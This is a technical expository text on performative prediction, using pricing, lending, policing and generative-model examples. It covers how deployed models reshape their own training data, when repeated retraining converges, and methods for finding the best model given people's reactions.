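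Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score $p=0.5x$, where $x$ measures the applicant's debts, and the risk of default is $ax+bp$. Since $p$ is always half of $x$, the risk is $(a+0.5b)x$, and the bank can estimate only the sum $a+0.5b$ from its data. If that sum is 0.6, the score may have no effect ($a=0.6$, $b=0$), or it may raise the risk through a higher interest rate ($a=0.4$, $b=0.4$). Collecting more data can't distinguish the two cases, because applicants with the same debts always get the same score. But if the bank adopted a new score, $p=x$, the risk per unit of debt would stay at 0.6 in the first case and rise to 0.8 in the second.

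The same difficulty arises whenever a fixed, continuous formula turns features into predictions. Analysts can resolve it by assuming a shape for the response, but the result then depends on that assumption. A formula with a jump is more informative, because almost identical people get different predictions on either side of the jump. Such a jump made the Wisconsin estimate possible.

Randomisation is better still. If the bank adds a small random amount to each score, applicants with the same debts get different scores, and any systematic difference in their default rates must come from the scores. By a rough calculation, randomly labelling the same 1,888 Wisconsin students near the high-risk cut-off would have made the confidence interval about half as wide, enough to distinguish an effect of 4.8 points from zero. The state would have had to withhold the high-risk label from some students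 who qualified for it, but only from those who barely did.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that a developer can run before training a model at all. It gives each person a prediction of 0 or 1 at random, waits for the outcomes and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the outcome occurs with probability $\alpha_0$ after one prediction and $\alpha_1$ after the other, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the average of the two. By their estimate, each group then needs

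$$N=7.68\times\frac{\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

people for a test at the usual 5% significance level. For probabilities of 40% and 20%, this gives about 40 people. For 40% and 38%, it gives about 4,600.

These numbers are too low for a reliable test. The formula gives the sample size at which a typical result only just reaches significance, so a test of that size misses a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl warn that some effects are too small to find with any practical number of random predictions.

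Researchers who knew of no public dataset built to study outcome performativity tried their test for it on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A position on a page isn't really a forecast, so the result shows more about how the test behaves on real data than about how people respond to predictions.

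The test can also miss large effects. If a warning helps half the people and harms the other half equally, the test's two groups have the same average outcome, so a negative result doesn't show that predictions have no influence. Gower-Winter and Krempl add that outcomes may take years to arrive and may be recorded incorrectly. Random predictions also have to be believable, because a doctor who knows a warning came from a coin toss will ignore it. If the doctor doesn't know, patients may get the wrong treatment.

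A less drastic option is to leave the predictions unaltered and randomise who sees them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials in which some randomly chosen clinicians have access to the model and others don't. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups shows directly whether the model helps, regardless of how its AUC changes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

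When people affect one another, the experiment has to compare whole groups. If a navigation service shows a forecast to a random half of the drivers in a city, both halves sit in the same traffic, so comparing them misses much of the forecast's effect. The service would need to vary its forecasts between cities or days. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest charging slightly different prices in different local markets.

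Even a careful pilot may not predict what happens on a larger scale. Advice to take a country road works well when a hundred drivers follow it but badly when ten thousand do. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study this problem through the example of job centres that use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. They derive upper limits on a model's error when both the pilot group and the wider population react to its predictions. In the worst case they consider, the pilot group's reaction makes the predictions come true, while the population's reaction makes them false. Using German labour-market records, they show that the more people a job centre sends on training courses in response to its predictions, the less its data can guarantee about how the model will perform elsewhere.

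## Retraining on data the last model changed

Most companies deploy a model, wait for new data, train the next model on that data, and repeat, rather than trying to work out in advance how people will react. Each model is therefore trained on data from people who were reacting to the previous one. Sometimes the models soon stop changing, but in other cases each correction makes a larger one necessary.

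### A model and the data it causes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field of the same name, gave this cycle a mathematical form. It replaces the fixed distribution $D$ of ordinary training with a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The map covers both applicants who rearrange their debts and patients whose treatment depends on a forecast. The distribution depends only on the deployed model, not on earlier ones, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

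Sensitivity, written $\varepsilon$, is the most the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters:

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\leq\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If $\varepsilon=0$, the model has no effect on the data.

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

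$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, because the model affects both the predictions and the data. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A company can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting new data and retraining. If retraining produces the same model, the model is stable. A stable model is the counterpart of a published forecast that comes true, except that the model can still make large errors if no other candidate fits the new data better.

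Take a firm that sets a price $\theta$ and observes demand $z$. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a distribution map for pricing, credited to Izzo and colleagues, in which average demand falls in proportion to the price. Suppose average demand is $10-\varepsilon\theta$ and the firm's loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta)=-\theta z+\frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

The first term is revenue with its sign reversed, and the second is a penalty for high prices. If the firm takes average demand $\bar z$ as given, the slope of its loss is $-\bar z+\theta$, so the best price is $\bar z$. Each retraining therefore sets the next price to $10-\varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ is the previous price.

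| Retraining round | Price when $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Price when $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 6.875 | 9.06 |

With the weaker reaction, the price settles at 6.67, which is stable because a price of 6.67 produces demand of 6.67. With the stronger reaction, the price never settles. After 9.06 the formula gives negative demand, and if demand and price can't go below zero, the firm will alternate between prices of 0 and 10 forever. A price of 4 would be stable, but each retraining in the table moves the price further from it.

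### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a condition under which retraining must settle. It depends on two properties of the loss:

- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its best parameters. Moving one unit away from them changes the slope by at least $\gamma$.
- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the data can affect that slope. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most $\beta$.

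If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. In the pricing example $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the firm's retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Measuring prices in cents would make both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma/\beta$ a hundred times smaller, so it would not affect whether the condition holds.

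The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces after $\theta$, and $G(\theta')$ the one it produces after $\theta'$. The two sets of data are at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ apart. At $G(\theta')$, the average loss on the second set is flat, because that is its minimum. On the first set, the slope at the same point can be at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, by smoothness. But by strong convexity it must be at least $\gamma$ times the distance from $G(\theta')$ to the first set's own minimum, $G(\theta)$. Putting the two together gives

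$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\leq\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Such a map is called a contraction, and by a standard theorem, repeating it leads to a single fixed point, which here is the stable model. After $k$ rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^k$ times the starting distance. Cutting the distance to a hundredth takes at most 7 rounds if the ratio is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99.

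Retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. The second column of the price table shows what can happen when $\varepsilon$ is too large. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even when the reaction is tiny. In a counterexample from the paper, the loss is proportional to $y\theta$, the parameter $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome $y$ equals $\varepsilon\theta$. The loss has no curvature, so for any nonzero $y$ its minimum is at one of the limits. If the last model was 1, the outcome is slightly positive and retraining gives −1. The outcome is then slightly negative, and retraining gives 1 again.

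Without smoothness, a small change in the data could greatly change the best model. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, and the firm's best price is 10 when demand is above 9.95 and 2 when it is below. A price of 10 lowers demand to 9.90, so the firm switches to 2. Demand then rises to 9.98, so the firm switches back to 10.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 real records from a public credit dataset. A formula changed three of each applicant's ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the model's weights. In the paper, $\gamma$ was about 0.054 and $\beta$ at least 2, so the theorem covered only values of $\varepsilon$ below about 0.027. Only one of the tested values, 0.01, was that low. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large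 ones.

A cautious firm might also move only part of the way towards each retrained price. If it moves a fifth of the way when $\varepsilon=1.5$, its price goes from 5 to 4.5, 4.25 and 4.13, and settles at 4. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless proves that when $\varepsilon$ is above $\gamma/\beta$, no step size guarantees convergence. Both results hold because $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people react but not in which direction. If higher prices attracted buyers, so that demand was $10+1.5\theta$, each retraining would call for a higher price than the last, and smaller steps would only slow the rise.

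### A stable model can be the worst one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A company that keeps getting the same model when it retrains learns nothing about how a very different model would have performed.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with $\varepsilon$ between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$ in which methods that look for stable models converge to the highest possible performative risk. For example, suppose people want a luxury good only because it is expensive, so that demand is $0.75\theta$, and the firm's loss is the same as before. Starting from a price of 8, retraining gives 6, 4.5, 3.4 and so on towards zero. Each new price is the best one for the demand the firm has just seen, but the performative risk, $-\theta^2/4$, rises from −16 to −9 to −5.1 and ends at 0, where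 the firm sells nothing. The theorem's condition holds throughout, since 0.75 is below 1.

### How often to deploy

The theorem assumes that a company knows the whole distribution after each deployment, but in practice it sees one case at a time. After each case, the company can deploy the updated model immediately or keep collecting data under the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call these strategies greedy and lazy deployment.

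Their example is a service that predicts travel time on one route. The trip takes 30 minutes in good weather, and rain adds 15. Each minute the service predicts above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. In the rain, the stable model correctly predicts 40 minutes, because its forecast removes 5 of the 45 minutes the trip would otherwise take. A greedy service adjusts its model after every trip and publishes it immediately, while a lazy one might collect a month of trips before publishing.

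Both strategies reach the stable model when $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. With greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to it falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ deployments, as it would without any feedback. Lazy deployment can make this error fall in proportion to $1/k^2$ or faster if the company collects more and more data between deployments. Ignoring constants, a greedy company needs 100 deployments and 100 observations to reduce the error to a hundredth, while a lazy company could do it in 10 deployments with nearly 600 observations.

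The lazy strategy therefore suits a company with plenty of data and expensive deployments. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, lazy deployment also generally did better than greedy deployment when people reacted strongly to the model, and worse when they reacted weakly. When reactions are strong, each hasty update changes the data before the company has had time to learn from them.

### When people react slowly

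The distribution map describes the data after people have finished reacting, but not how long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a model works. A lender also has to wait, perhaps for years, to see who defaults.

To handle slow reactions, Brown and colleagues proposed a version that Kehrenberg and colleagues call stateful. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the deployed model and the current distribution. A stable pair is a model and a distribution that leave each other unchanged.

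Slow reactions can make retraining safer. In the pricing example with $\varepsilon=1.5$, suppose the price and demand both start at 5, and demand moves only halfway to its new level before the firm retrains. The price then goes to 3.75, 4.06 and 3.98, and settles at 4. The firm sees only half of each reaction, so it doesn't overcorrect. If it switched to retraining once a year to save money, after demand had fully adjusted, it would get the unstable sequence in the table. Its earlier data would also have led it to underestimate how strongly customers react.

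Waiting for people to adjust fully before each retraining can take impractically long. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for a company that has to learn from real deployments under these conditions.

### People who don't react at all

Strategic classification, where people spend effort or money to change their features, is a special case of the framework, but its usual model of behaviour doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Each applicant either changes their features just enough to reach the cutoff or doesn't change them at all, so a tiny change in the cutoff can cause a large change in some people's features.

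In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that this model has no stable rule if any fraction of the population, however small, doesn't respond to the rule. The lender example from earlier, with ten applicants at each score, shows why. Applicants who start at 60 or above will repay, and anyone can buy up to ten points. If everyone is strategic, a cutoff of 70 makes no mistakes, so it is stable.

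Now suppose one applicant in ten never buys points. Under a cutoff of 70, the lender sees ten people in the sixties who repay other debts reliably, so retraining lowers the cutoff to 60. Nine of the ten people at each score in the fifties then buy their way up to 60, where 90 bad risks join 10 good ones. Retraining raises the cutoff to 61, then to 62, 63, 64 and 65. By then fewer bad risks can reach it, and it is better to admit the honest people just below. The cutoff drops back to 60 and the cycle starts again. (The example assumes that the lender eventually learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.)

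This cycle requires people to aim at the cutoff with unrealistic precision. If everyone did, scores would pile up there and leave a gap below. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that American credit scores from 2003 show no such pile-up at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Yelp restaurant ratings also show no significant pile-up at the points where the site rounds them to the next half star. Scores in New York's school exit exams did pile up at the pass mark, but the teachers who graded the exams caused this, and it stopped after a grading reform. Colombian officials who edited poverty scores had similarly precise control.

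Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that people respond to a slightly wrong idea of the rule, and that their errors differ. A small change in the cutoff then changes the overall data only a little, which guarantees a stable rule even if some people don't respond.

People who don't react can even help. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the two sources of change:

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$$

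Here $P_t$ is a distribution that the model can't influence, and $\alpha_t$ is its share of the data at time $t$. Only the rest of the data reacts to the model, so the contraction ratio falls from $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ to $(1-\alpha_t)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Suppose $\varepsilon=1.5$ in the pricing example, but 40% of customers buy the same amount at any price. Average demand is then $10-0.9\theta$, and retraining from $\theta=5$ gives 5.5, 5.05 and 5.46 and settles at 5.26. The lender's endless cycle falls outside this result, because Lee and Zrnic assume that the data move smoothly with the model.

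The outside part may change by itself, for example with the seasons, and the stable model then moves too. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss from tracking it by a constant times the sum of the first model's distance from the initial stable model and the total distance the stable model moves. The constant grows with $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the largest contraction ratio, so each movement raises the bound more for a company close to the threshold. In their credit-scoring simulation, a larger outside share improved retraining when that part of the data stayed fixed and harmed it when that part jumped at random every round.

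### Strong feedback and stable signals

The results so far mostly require the model's influence to be small. A video service may have a much larger influence, because it decides what people see. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens then, and assumes that the average outcome has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]=s(x)+b\,f(x)$$

Here $s$ is a stable signal that the model doesn't affect, such as a video's quality, $f$ is the model's prediction, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. If retraining also includes a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction, the update is

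$$f_{t+1}(x)=\frac{s(x)+b\,f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

Retraining with a penalty converges when $|b|<1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. Engineers normally add such penalties to stop a model from memorising its sample.

Suppose quality is worth 2 minutes of watch time for video A and 1 minute for video B, but the first model predicts 1 minute for A and 5 for B. Feedback is strong, with $b=3$. Without a penalty, the predictions grow for ever and B stays ahead. With $\delta=5$, they develop as follows:

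| Round | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The better video overtakes the other in the fourth round and ends with a prediction twice as high. But the predictions are badly wrong. At the limit, people watch A for 4 minutes, six times as long as the model predicts. Hardt accepts this and concludes that the ranking is still correct but the absolute numbers are not. When feedback is positive, a service that only needs to rank videos can get a similar effect by rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round.

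Even the ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. If $b$ is 5 for B and still 3 for A, B's prediction settles at 1.00 and A's at 0.67, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's formulas allow for this case, and the retrained model still converges, but its prediction for B partly reflects how heavily the service promotes B.

Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. If the feedback is linear and doesn't change over time, the firm can calculate its strength from three successive models. The unstable prices 5, 2.5 and 6.25 changed by −2.5 and then by 3.75, so $b=3.75/(-2.5)=-1.5$. The stable part is $2.5+1.5\times5=10$, and the stable price is $10/(1+1.5)=4$. The firm could set this price after two rounds. This doesn't work if demand is also changing for other reasons, and sampling noise in real data would affect the estimate.

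### Police records that follow the patrols

Some systems affect the data they are later trained on. Police forces have used software that predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so predictions that direct patrols also influence the next set of records. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues used a mathematical model to explain how this can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

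Suppose two districts each have 10 crimes a day. One has 51 crimes on record and the other has 50. Every day, the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records the 10 crimes it finds there. After 100 days, the first district has 1,051 recorded crimes and the second still has 50, although the same number of crimes took place in each over that time.

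Dividing patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme but doesn't solve the problem. If two districts have equal crime but one starts with 60% of the records, that district gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records. If it has 10% more crime than the other, its share of patrols gradually rises towards 100%.

The force can correct for this if it knows where its patrols went. If one district gets a fifth of the patrols and another gets four fifths, it could weight each recorded crime by 5 in the first district and by 1.25 in the second. Crimes that residents report can also provide a stable signal, as long as reporting doesn't depend on patrols.

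Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues note. Deterrence lowers crime in the predicted places, while closer observation raises the number of crimes recorded there. The records alone don't show how large each effect is. Old records also stay in the database, so the next prediction depends on the whole history of patrols. Modelling this loop therefore requires the stateful version of the framework.

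### Models trained on their own output

The text and images that AI models generate can end up in the training data of later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues warned of "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose parts of the original distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a hypothetical scenario.

Rare patterns in the data are the most likely to disappear. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, and each model learns only from 1,000 texts written by the previous one. The first batch has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase. If the phrase is missing, and each model copies the frequencies it sees, no later model will write it. The chance that the phrase disappears within ten generations is about 84%.

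Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse is avoidable if developers keep the original data and add generated data to it. For a model that only has to learn an average, training each generation only on a fresh batch from the last model makes the sampling errors add up, and the hundredth model's typical error is 10 times the first one's. If developers keep every batch, each new one is a smaller part of the total, and the typical error never exceeds the first model's by more than about 28%.

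Hardt's 2026 paper examines how long an initial error lasts when each model trains on the previous model's output. It assumes unlimited data, which rules out collapse through sampling error, so a model that trains only on its own output never changes. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% a round and halves in about seven rounds.

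Keeping all the old data makes this repair much slower. If 10% of each addition is new human data but nothing leaves the pool, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Keeping old data protects rare phrases from being lost by chance, but it also preserves early mistakes. Without new human data, the error in the original pool is permanent.

People often choose which outputs survive by sharing or editing the ones they like. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which users pick from a model's outputs, the next model trains on their picks, and users' tastes drift towards what they see. If the training data consist only of these picks, any kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over completely, which they call "winner lock-in".

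Suppose 52% of a model's pictures show cats and the rest show dogs. Users see two pictures at a time, and pick the cat 60% of the time when they see one of each. If the model is repeatedly retrained on the pictures users pick, the share of cats rises to 57% after one round and 90% after ten, with no change in users' tastes. If half of each training set is instead a fixed collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the share settles at 55%.

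Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, retraining leads to the same outcome from any starting point. The amount they require is probably much more than necessary. Under their sensitivity bound, the proof applies only if less than about a sixth of the training data is generated, and the limit is lower if users have clear preferences. In the cat example, half reference data was enough to prevent a takeover.

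### The missing measurements

The theory has grown quickly, but Kehrenberg and colleagues, whose survey appeared in February 2026, knew of no distribution map collected from real deployments. Researchers either invent the whole map, as in the pricing example, or add an assumed reaction to a real dataset, as in the credit-scoring simulations. The Kenyan phone experiment measured how real people changed single behaviours for money, but not how a whole population's data varied with the model.

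Kehrenberg and colleagues give several reasons. An experiment reveals the map only for the models deployed in it, which may not include any stable ones. The results also apply to only one type of model, because the parameters of another type mean something different. And deploying many models, including bad ones, on real people could be very expensive or unethical.

The sensitivity condition is particularly hard to verify because it covers every possible pair of models. If a firm raises its price from 5 to 6 and average demand falls by 0.4, it knows that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4, but it can't rule out that demand would collapse at a price of 7. It can, however, observe whether its successive models are getting closer together, provided it keeps the old ones and little else in the market has changed.

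## Choosing a model for the data it will cause

When retraining settles on a stable model, a different model may still do better. In the pricing example with average demand of $10-0.5\theta$, the performative risk of a price $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=-\theta(10-0.5\theta)+\frac{\theta^2}{2}=\theta^2-10\theta$$

Retraining leads the firm to a price of 6.67, where the performative risk is −22.2. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. Here it is a price of 5, where the risk is −25.

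### Why current data hide the better price

At a price of 6.67, the firm sees average demand of 6.67. If it uses these data to judge other prices, it assumes that demand will stay the same.

| Price | Loss calculated from demand at 6.67 | Actual performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.8 | −25.0 |
| 6.67 | −22.2 | −22.2 |
| 8 | −21.3 | −16.0 |

Based on the firm's data, cutting the price to 5 therefore looks like a mistake. If the firm cut it anyway, demand would rise to 7.5 and, based on the new data, a price of 7.5 would appear to reduce the loss to −28.1. Raising the price to 7.5 would actually result in a loss of −18.75. Ordinary retraining moves the firm away from the optimal price even if it starts there.

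Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of a new model into two parts. Cutting the price from 6.67 to 5 raises the loss by 1.4 on the data the old price produced, but it also raises demand, which lowers the loss by 4.2. They call this second effect steering, which means lowering the loss by changing the data rather than by fitting it better.

Optimality is also harder to check than stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check for optimality, a company has to know how every other candidate model would perform on the data that model would cause.

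Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound is often too loose to help. If the firm's prices can range from 0 to 10, then $L_z$ is 10, and the bound only guarantees that the stable and optimal prices are within 10 of each other, which is true of any two prices in that range.

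Retraining can also completely fail to account for a reaction to the forecast. Suppose an outcome averages 10 whatever the forecast, but its standard deviation equals the forecast. Retraining to minimise squared error gives a forecast of 10, which is right on average and has a mean squared error of 100. A forecast of 5 is too low on average, but it makes the outcome less variable, so its mean squared error is only 50. This is a specific case of an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, in which the gap between the stable and optimal forecasts can be arbitrarily large.

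### Small trial changes

The simplest way to look for a better model is to change the deployed one slightly and see what happens. If the firm tries prices of 6.6 and 6.8, it gets losses of −22.44 and −21.76. The lower price gives the lower loss, so the firm moves down and tries again. Mathematicians call this derivative-free optimisation, because it estimates the slope of the performative risk from trials instead of calculating it from a formula, so the firm doesn't need a theory of why customers react.

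Testing small price changes takes a lot of data, because they produce small differences in demand. If individual demand has a standard deviation of 2, the firm needs about 6,000 observations at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in demand between prices of 6.6 and 6.8. With prices of 5.7 and 7.7, it needs about 60. Larger changes need fewer observations, but they give less information about the slope at any one point, and one of the two prices is usually clearly bad.

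Small steps can also lead to a poor solution. Suppose 70 customers will pay up to $4 for a product and another 30 will pay up to $12. A firm that starts at $10 earns more with each small increase until it reaches $12, where it earns $360. A price of $4 would earn $400, but any small cut from $12 lowers revenue, so the firm stays at $12.

This can't happen if the performative risk is convex, which means that it never curves downwards. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that its curvature is at least

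$$\gamma-2\varepsilon\beta$$

where, as before, $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss and $\beta$ limits how much the data affect its slope. The result requires an extra condition called mixture dominance. Roughly, a model halfway between two others must produce data on which the expected loss is no higher than on an equal mix of the data from those two.

Under these conditions the performative risk is convex if $\varepsilon\leq\gamma/2\beta$, half the limit for retraining. This limit allows for the worst direction of reaction. For the luxury good, where higher prices attract buyers, the curvature is exactly $1-2\varepsilon$. When higher prices put buyers off, it is $1+2\varepsilon$, so the risk is convex however strongly they react. In that case, at $\varepsilon=1.5$, full retraining never settles, but trial changes would still lead the firm to the optimal price of 2.5. The risk at that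 price is −12.5, compared with −8 at the stable price of 4.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* gives a similar example from elections. In it, forecasting a large margin keeps some voters at home, which changes the result. If the result shifts in proportion to the model's parameters, the performative risk under squared error is convex however strongly voters react.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

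When the risk may have several low points, a company has to search more widely. Deploying a bad model causes losses, so the company has to balance learning about new models against using the best one found so far. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

A gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about the others. A company that deploys a model sees the whole resulting distribution of data, and can calculate how any other model would have done on it. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use this to put limits on the risk of models that nobody has tried. Let $R(\theta',\theta)$ be the expected loss of an untried model $\theta'$ on the data that the deployed model $\theta$ produced. Then

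$$\big|\mathrm{PR}(\theta')-R(\theta',\theta)\big|\leq L_z\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta'-\theta\|$$

Switching from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta'-\theta\|$ on average, and each unit of movement changes the loss by at most $L_z$. The company already knows its loss function, so it is uncertain only about how the data will move.

Suppose the firm has deployed a price of 6.67 and knows that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. On the data from that deployment, a price of 2 would have a loss of −11.3. Cutting the price by 4.67 can change average demand by at most 2.33, and each unit of demand is worth 2 at the new price, so the loss can change by at most 4.7. The loss at a price of 2 is therefore −16 at best, which is worse than the −22.2 the firm already gets. The same calculation rules out every price below 3.3. A price of 5 is worth trying because its loss could be as low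 as −25.

Once the firm has tried 5, it can rule out every other price below 7.5. It still has to consider higher prices, because $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the reaction but not its direction. If the highest allowed price is 10, one deployment at that price would settle the question.

The full algorithm works in phases. It spreads test models across the region still in contention, collects enough data on each to estimate the losses, discards whatever the bounds exclude, and repeats with a finer grid. If people don't react at all, a single deployment can provide all the data the company needs, whereas a gambler would still have to try every machine.

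Reactions make the search much slower. The upper bound on the gap between the final model and the optimal one shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(d+2)}$ after $T$ deployments, where $d$ is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are nearly optimal. Halving this bound takes 8 times as many deployments if $d=1$ and about 4,000 times as many if $d=10$. These are worst-case guarantees, but they suggest that searching the parameters of a large neural network this way is probably impractical.

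The method also requires a value for $\varepsilon$, which Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge is generally unknown. If the firm assumed $\varepsilon=1$ to be safe, its first deployment would eliminate only prices below 2.2. If it assumed 0.1, it would wrongly eliminate every price below 5.6, including the best one.

### Fitting a model of the response

A company that has some idea how people react can search much faster. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, describe a general procedure in which the company deploys a varied set of models, uses the results to estimate how the data depend on the model, and then computes the best model under that estimate without further deployments.

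If the pricing firm tries prices of 4 and 8, it sees average demand of 8 and 6. The straight line through these points is $10-0.5\theta$, and the best price for that line is 5. The firm has to vary its price to learn this, just as a bank has to vary its scores to separate their effect from that of an applicant's debts.

The estimated response will never be exactly right. Lin and Zrnic show that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

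$$2\,(\text{misspecification error}+\text{statistical error})$$

The misspecification error is the largest error the fitted response would cause in any model's estimated risk, even with unlimited data. The statistical error comes from limited data. The factor of 2 appears because the fitted response can make the chosen model look better than it is and the truly best model look worse than it is.

A wrong response model can do little harm. Suppose true demand follows the curve $10-0.05\theta^2$, but the firm tries prices evenly spread from 0 to 10 and fits a straight line. Using that line, the firm would choose a price of 5.42. The best price is 5.49, and the mistake costs the firm less than 0.01. Retraining would settle at 7.32 and cost the firm nearly 5.

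But suppose demand is $10-0.5\theta$ at prices up to a rival's price of 2.5, and 5 units less than that formula gives at higher prices. The fitted line now leads to a price of 2.9, just past the drop, where the risk is −6.1, compared with −18.75 at 2.5. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because no straight line can represent the drop.

With limited data, a moderately wrong response model can still beat a method that assumes almost nothing. The model's statistical error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ observations. Ignoring constants, a five-parameter model with 10,000 observations, each from a separate deployment, has a statistical error of about 0.01, while the bandit guarantee is about 0.27. The bandit method eventually does better because its error goes to zero and the misspecification error doesn't, but this may take longer than any company can wait.

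Lin and Zrnic also consider a population in which most people behave as the model assumes and the rest do anything at all. If the loss always lies between −1 and 1 and 5% of people are unpredictable, the misspecification adds at most 0.2 to the risk. A company can therefore put an upper limit on the added risk even if it knows only the size of its model's errors. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also limits the distance between the calculated and true optimal models, provided that the performative risk, real or fitted, curves sharply enough.

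Their simulations match the theory. When the assumed response had the right form, the fitted method quickly approached the lowest possible risk. When it had the wrong form, the method quickly levelled off at a somewhat higher risk, while derivative-free search improved slowly.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* compared the methods on the simulated lender from the original work on performative prediction. Fitting the response took a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. When applicants reacted very strongly, the fitted method lost only a little accuracy, while derivative-free search failed despite extensive tuning. However, the comparison favours the fitted method because the simulated applicants react exactly as it assumes.

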